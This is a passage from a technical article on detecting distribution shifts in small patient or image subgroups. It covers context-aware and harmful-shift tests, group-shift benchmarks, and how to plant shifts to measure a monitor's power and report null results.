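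Even with a perfect threshold, power against the rare change cannot exceed 8% unless the operator explains some of the drift. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting each observation's expected value from known influences such as the season, then monitoring the differences from the prediction. If this reduced the unexplained drift from 0.02 to 0.005, power could rise to 52%. The prediction model should not use the recent data it is meant to check, or it may learn the failure as part of the normal pattern.

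### Conditioning on known context

Context-aware drift detection compares new inputs only with reference inputs from similar circumstances. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a camera that photographs animals day and night. A nighttime batch containing only wolves and owls should not raise an alarm, but an owl in a daytime batch should.

Their method has three steps.

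1. It takes some of the contexts in the new batch, such as times of day, and for each one estimates the squared MMD between old and new inputs, giving most weight to inputs from similar contexts.
2. It averages these distances over the chosen contexts.
3. It calibrates the result by randomly relabelling inputs as old or new. An ordinary shuffle would destroy the link between context and period, so the method relabels each input with the probability that an input from its context would be new.

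In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the range of contexts made ordinary two-sample tests raise far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test kept its false alarms at the intended rate. The team also divided photographs into six broad classes, used the model's predictions as context and changed the images within some classes. The context-aware test was about as powerful as ordinary MMD when three or more classes changed and more powerful when only one or two did, though even one class in six is a much larger group than one input in a hundred.

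The formula suggests that the advantage can be larger for rarer groups. If the context identifies the scanner and one scanner's images change, the average distance is ε MMD²(G, G′), whereas ordinary MMD gives ε² MMD²(G, G′). At ε = 1%, the first is 100 times the second. The advantage disappears if the recorded context does not separate the group from other inputs.

The operator has to record the context in both periods, and every context in the new batch must also occur in the reference sample. Conditioning on season therefore requires a reference sample that covers the whole year, and a newly opened site has no reference data to be compared with. By design, the method also ignores changes in how often each context occurs. If scanner is part of the context, the share of images from a scanner on which the model has always done badly could grow from 1% to 3% without triggering an alarm, so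 the operator should count each group's inputs separately.

*Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) combines conditioning with a betting test. The method mainly compares pairs of responses to the same input, such as the outputs of the current model and a candidate replacement running alongside it. The operator can restrict the test to a chosen region, for example one scanner's images. Checking whether a model's predictions still match reality requires labels, because the second response must then be the true outcome.

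### Testing for harm instead of difference

The operator can also ignore any shift that leaves the model's errors within a chosen tolerance. The first of Dolin and colleagues' two tests uses labels to check this. Feng and colleagues suggest shortening the wait for labels by using an earlier outcome, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

Labels can also make a harmless situation look harmful. If a model warns of low blood pressure and the staff treat the patient in time, no episode follows and the warning counts as an error. Feng and colleagues point out that a more effective model will therefore appear to get worse faster. Withholding predictions for a random subset of patients would solve this, but it raises ethical problems.

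*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. The method uses labelled reference data to choose a cut-off above which a predicted error counts as high, then tracks the share of new inputs above it. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound for this share, valid at all times, exceeds an upper bound from the reference data plus the tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that inputs with a high predicted error but a low true error do not become more common.

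The second model only needs to roughly separate high errors from low ones. The team trained income-prediction models on US census data from single states, then applied them to other states and years. The test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 inputs after the change, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. A version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

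This test can still miss a failure in a small group, because it measures a share of all inputs. A fall from 95% to 50% accuracy in a 1% group adds only 0.45 percentage points to the overall error rate, so a test with a tolerance of one point misses it here too. Even with no tolerance, the confidence bound for the reference data is wider than 0.45 points unless that sample contains at least 74,000 labelled cases. The test also averages over all inputs since monitoring began, so if the change comes after a month of normal data, a month later the average will have risen by only half as much as the error rate. The second model was trained on old errors, so it may predict low errors for the images on which the first model has just begun to fail.

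*WATCH* (2025) uses a betting test that adapts to mild changes in the inputs by reweighting the reference data. In one experiment, a model predicted medical spending as a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. After the inputs shifted, the ranges contained the true value more often than before. A standard betting test still raised an alarm, but the reweighted test did not. However, coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, is also an average, so a shift that severely reduced it in a 1% group would barely change the overall figure and would look almost harmless.

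Allowing a tolerance adds little to the sample size needed when the test is confined to the group. Even if the operator accepts a fall of up to ten percentage points in the group, a one-sided test needs only about 15 labelled members from each period to detect the fall to 50%, by the normal approximation, and a few more in practice. That many inputs from the group arrive in a day, so the delay depends almost entirely on how soon they are labelled.

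## Measuring a monitor's power with benchmarks and planted shifts

The batch sizes calculated so far assume independent inputs and changes of a known size. A real monitor's power also depends on its preprocessing steps, feature extractor and reference sample, so it can differ from the calculated value. The operator can measure it by running the monitor on data that contain a known shift. Public benchmarks for shifts between groups might supply such data, although researchers built them for a different purpose.

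### What the benchmarks contain

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds benchmark, which consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a model can classify most images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model trained in the standard way was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate in its worst group. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has a similar structure. The model predicts hair colour, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Average accuracy was 94.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

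Sagawa and colleagues used these benchmarks to test group DRO, a training method that minimises the error of the group with the highest error. Combined with a strong penalty that stopped the model from memorising its training images, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tested models on groups they had never seen. It combined the classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, into broader classes such as "dog", then trained models on some subclasses and tested them on others. For example, a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, but people doing a simpler version of the task lost little accuracy.

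The ten datasets in Koh, Sagawa and colleagues' *WILDS* (2020) come from real applications. In some, the test data come from new hospitals or cameras, while in others the groups stay the same but their proportions change (a "subpopulation shift"). One subpopulation-shift dataset contains 448,000 online comments in 16 groups, and the model has to recognise toxic comments whichever demographic group they mention. On satellite images, a model was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa.

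*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison, covering over 10,000 models trained with 20 methods on 12 datasets. For five of these datasets, the table shows the smallest training group and the worst-group accuracy of standard training.

| Dataset | Type of data | Training examples | Smallest group | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Photographs | 4,795 | 56 (1.2%) | 69.1% |
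| CelebA | Photographs | 162,770 | 1,387 (0.9%) | 57.6% |
| CivilComments | Online comments | 148,304 | 1,003 (0.7%) | 63.2% |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 167,093 | 506 (0.3%) | 41.7% |
| CXRMultisite | Chest X-rays | 338,134 | 574 (0.2%) | 50.1% |

The specialised methods helped when a misleading feature, such as the background, was correlated with the label, or when one label was rare. They helped little when a whole type of input was rare, and did slightly worse than standard training when a type was missing from the training data. Monitoring matters most in the last two cases, because better training has not solved them. Yang and colleagues also warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone. Models that scored higher on it tended to have lower precision in their worst class, meaning that a larger share of their predictions of that class were wrong.

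Results since then show little progress on the older benchmarks. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 84.07% on CelebA, with an average of 91.19%. The worst-group figure equals group DRO's best result in the same experiments but is below the 88.3% that Sagawa and colleagues reached in 2019 by stopping training early. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) excludes Waterbirds because results on it have stopped improving, some of its labels are wrong and its smallest group is tiny.

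Some newer versions of these benchmarks also change the smallest group itself. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for example, changes the mix of bird species within Waterbirds' smallest group between training and testing. A monitor should catch this kind of within-group change, but the paper measures only the models' accuracy after the change.

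### Why the scores say nothing about detection

Worst-group accuracy describes a trained model. Calculating it doesn't involve a reference sample, a batch or an alarm, so it doesn't measure a monitor's power or false-alarm rate. It can still help an operator choose what to test, because growth in a group with low accuracy would do harm.

The shifts in these benchmarks also affect a large share of the inputs. A model with high worst-group accuracy should do well on any mixture of the groups, because the hardest mixture contains only the worst group. BREEDS replaces every subclass, so ε is 100%. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images and 11.1% of the test images, according to the group counts in *SAGE* (2026). Sagawa and colleagues put equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and water in the test set to measure accuracy in the rare groups more precisely. As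 a result, 45% of the training images would have to switch groups to match the test set's proportions. A two-sample test that tells the two sets apart has therefore detected a change of 45 percentage points, rather than a change of one percentage point.

CelebA's test set keeps its natural proportions, with 180 blond men among 19,962 images. That is too few to estimate accuracy precisely, and the 41.1% has a margin of error of about seven points. Measuring power takes even more images. A batch of 10,000 in which 1% are blond men uses 100 of them, so 100 separate batches would need 10,000, but the training, validation and test sets together contain only 1,749.

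Some benchmarks measure detection. Giobergia and colleagues use synthetic loan applications with groups as small as 1%, but their detectors receive labels. Rabanser and colleagues test detection on images without labels, but go no lower than 10%. Santurkar and colleagues note that their method can also produce milder shifts, in which the old and new data share subclasses in different proportions. An operator could create a rare new kind of input by replacing 1% of a batch with images from unseen subclasses. This would measure a test's power on dogs and household objects, though, and its power on mammograms could be quite different.

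### How to plant a shift

A more direct approach is to plant a shift in the operator's own stored inputs and count how often the monitor detects it.

1. Choose a group, a kind of change and several strengths of that change. Fix the monitor's features, test and false-alarm rate.
2. Leave out any stored inputs from which the model or the monitor has already learned.
3. Draw a reference sample and a batch at random, with no patient in both.
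4. Plant the change in the batch. For a within-group change, alter the group's members. For a prevalence change, draw more of them. For a new kind of input, mix in examples that the reference sample lacks. Keep all other inputs at their reference distribution.
5. Run the complete monitor and record whether it raises an alarm.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times for each combination of affected fraction ε, strength and batch size n.
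7. Do the same with no change planted, to measure the false-alarm rate.

The monitor's minimum detectable fraction is the smallest ε at which it raises an alarm in 80% of repeats, for a given shift strength and batch size.

Koch and colleagues followed much the same plan in their 2023 study of retinal photographs, although they mostly filled their batches from a single group. They ran 100 repeats at each of six sample sizes from 10 to 500. When they varied the strength of the shift by drawing low-quality images more often, they also tested the normal proportion of these images, where the alarm rate stayed close to 5%. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised fewer false alarms than the 5% allowed, which they attributed to the Bonferroni correction. Being stricter than intended also leaves the test with less power than it could have.

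Step 5 uses the complete monitor because shortcuts, such as shrinking images to save time, can change the measured power. When Koch and colleagues reduced the photographs from 512 to 96 pixels across, their classifier-based test still detected a shift to lower image quality in 99% of trials with 100 images, but its detection rate for a shift to female patients fell from 78% to 8%. A study run on the small images would therefore have greatly underestimated the full-size monitor's power to detect the second shift.

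The number of changed inputs should vary from batch to batch, as it does in service. For example, with batches of 138 inputs and ε = 1%, the monitor that raises an alarm at the first blank frame has a power of 75%, because a quarter of batches in service would contain no blank frame. If the operator instead puts exactly one blank frame into every test batch, the monitor raises an alarm on all of them and its power appears to be 100%.

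The operator should also split the stored inputs again for every repeat. If the operator instead splits them once and draws all reference samples from one half and all batches from the other, with replacement, the test can detect slight chance differences between the halves. When each sample is as large as the half it comes from, a test comparing means at the 5% level will, on average, raise false alarms in about 17% of comparisons with no planted shift.

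### How many repeats are enough

A power p estimated from R repeats has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/R). For p = 80% and R = 100, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the 95% margin of error is about 8 points. A monitor that detects 80 of 100 planted shifts could therefore have a true power of 72% or 88%. To be 95% confident that the power is at least 80%, the operator needs 87 detections out of 100. Even 100 detections out of 100 show only that the power is probably above 97%.

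Estimating the false-alarm rate takes more than 100 repeats. If a monitor's true rate were 10%, twice the intended rate, 45% of tests on 100 unchanged batches would produce nine or fewer alarms, and nine would not look suspicious when five were expected. With 1,000 repeats, the margin of error shrinks to about 1.4 percentage points for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 2.5 points for a power of 80%. The extra repeats usually require only computing time.

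### An example with a patient group of 1%

About 1% of the retinal photographs come from Native American patients. In the 2023 study, the model graded diabetic eye disease correctly in 83.1% of their test images, compared with 86.8% of all test images. Suppose the clinics serving these patients buy new cameras that take sharper images, and the operator's monitor compares the average sharpness of 10,000 new images with that of 10,000 reference images. Would the monitor detect the change in cameras?

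The operator leaves out the 78,126 training images because the model would look more accurate on them than it is. The validation and test sets contain 52,360 images, 540 of them from the group. The operator sharpens those 540 by increasing amounts and runs the model on each version. Because the diagnoses are already known, the operator can see right away how much sharpening does harm. If accuracy starts to fall noticeably when sharpness has risen by one standard deviation and is unacceptable at two, the operator plants shifts of those two strengths.

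A batch of 10,000 contains about 100 images from the group. To plant a change in more than 1% of the batch, the operator also sharpens randomly chosen images from other patients. The test does not use ethnicity, so these are a fair substitute for more images from the group, as long as sharpening affects all patients' images alike.

The results in the table are illustrative values calculated from the formula for comparing averages, since nobody has run this study. Results from a real study would scatter around them.

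| Affected fraction | Alarms, change of one standard deviation | Alarms, change of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 11% | 29% |
| 2% | 29% | 81% |
| 3% | 56% | 99% |
| 4% | 81% | 100% |
| 5% | 94% | 100% |

The minimum detectable fraction is 4% for the weaker change and 2% for the stronger one. The group makes up only 1% of images, so the monitor would probably miss both. With 100 repeats, the 8-point margin of error in power makes the 4% figure uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points. With 1,000 repeats, that uncertainty falls to about 0.1 percentage points.

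If the clinics record ethnicity, the operator can repeat the study with a test that compares sharpness only within the group. With about 100 members in each sample, that test has 80% power to detect a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in the group's average. An increase of one standard deviation in 40% of the group would produce that rise, so the minimum detectable fraction is about 0.4% of all images, one-tenth of the minimum for a test on the overall average.

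Whether a given minimum detectable fraction is small enough depends on what the operator has promised. For policy experiments, Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, proposes measuring the smallest change in the mix of participants that would overturn a finding. The same reasoning applies to accuracy. If the operator has promised an overall accuracy of at least 85%, and only the share of Native American patients changes, that share would have to grow from 1% to about half of all images to break the promise. But if the operator has promised at least 80% accuracy in every group, a fall in accuracy of just over three points among these patients would break it. To keep watch on the second promise, the operator needs a monitor that can detect harmful changes in 1% of images or fewer.

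### How to report that a test found nothing

Roy and colleagues list three explanations for a clean audit: there may be no problem, the audit may have looked at the wrong features, or the group may have been too small. The printed result is the same in all three cases, so the reader can't tell which applies. A monitoring report of "no drift detected, p = 0.34" is ambiguous in the same way.

A more informative report gives the batch size, the test, the kinds of change planted in the power study and the smallest fraction that the test would have found. For the illustrative monitor above, it could read:

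The monitor compared the average sharpness of 10,000 images from 1–5 March with that of 10,000 validation images, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and reported no shift. In trials with planted changes, this test had 80% power to detect a rise in sharpness of one standard deviation in 4% of images, and 11% power when the same rise affected 1% of images. The trials covered only changes in sharpness.

Operators are most likely to leave out the fourth sentence, which is the most important one for patients in small groups. If the study planted several kinds of change, the report should give a minimum detectable fraction for each, not an average.

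### Common faults

A power study can make a monitor look better than it is if the planted changes are too easy to detect. In Koch and colleagues' 2023 study, a version of MMD with a trained kernel detected a batch of patients with other eye diseases every time with 200 images, but it detected a batch of women in 12% of trials.

The same thing happens when the operator plants the change in exactly the measurement that the monitor tracks, as in the sharpness example. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to identify why a model treats groups differently. It was right in all 144 simulated cases where they specified the right columns of data to examine. With the wrong columns, it detected none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. Someone who doesn't know how the monitor works should therefore choose at least some of the planted changes.

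Editing can also leave traces that make detection easier. If the operator saves the altered images in a new file format, a classifier may learn to recognise the format rather than the planted shift. Passing every unaltered image through the same software, with the strength of the change set to zero, removes this clue.

It is easy to overlook that repeats usually have to reuse the same rare cases. In 1,000 repeats of the retinal example, each of the 540 images from the group would appear about 370 times. More repeats make the estimate more precise for these 540 images but add no new patients. With only 56 images, as in Waterbirds' smallest training group, the group's measured average would typically be off by 0.13 standard deviations, and every repeat would share that error. The operator can roughly check for this problem by splitting the group's patients in half and running the study on each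 half. If the two minimum detectable fractions differ by much more than the margin of error, the group is too small for a precise answer. If the monitor trains a classifier, copies of a rare image must also not appear in both the training and the test data, because the classifier could memorize the image.

Even a large dataset may represent only one hospital or one year. Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM monitor on several simulated patient groups and 16 diseases. False alarms and missed shifts varied much more between patient groups than between diseases, so a threshold tuned on one group did not carry over to another. An operator with data from several sites should repeat the study at each site.

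Finally, some operators calculate power after a test finds no significant difference, using the observed difference as the size of the shift. This "observed power" only restates the p-value. For a two-sided test of averages at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 10%. Every nonsignificant result therefore seems to come from a weak test, even if the monitor had 99% power against the changes that matter. A meaningful calculation uses an affected fraction and a shift strength that the operator chose before seeing the batch.
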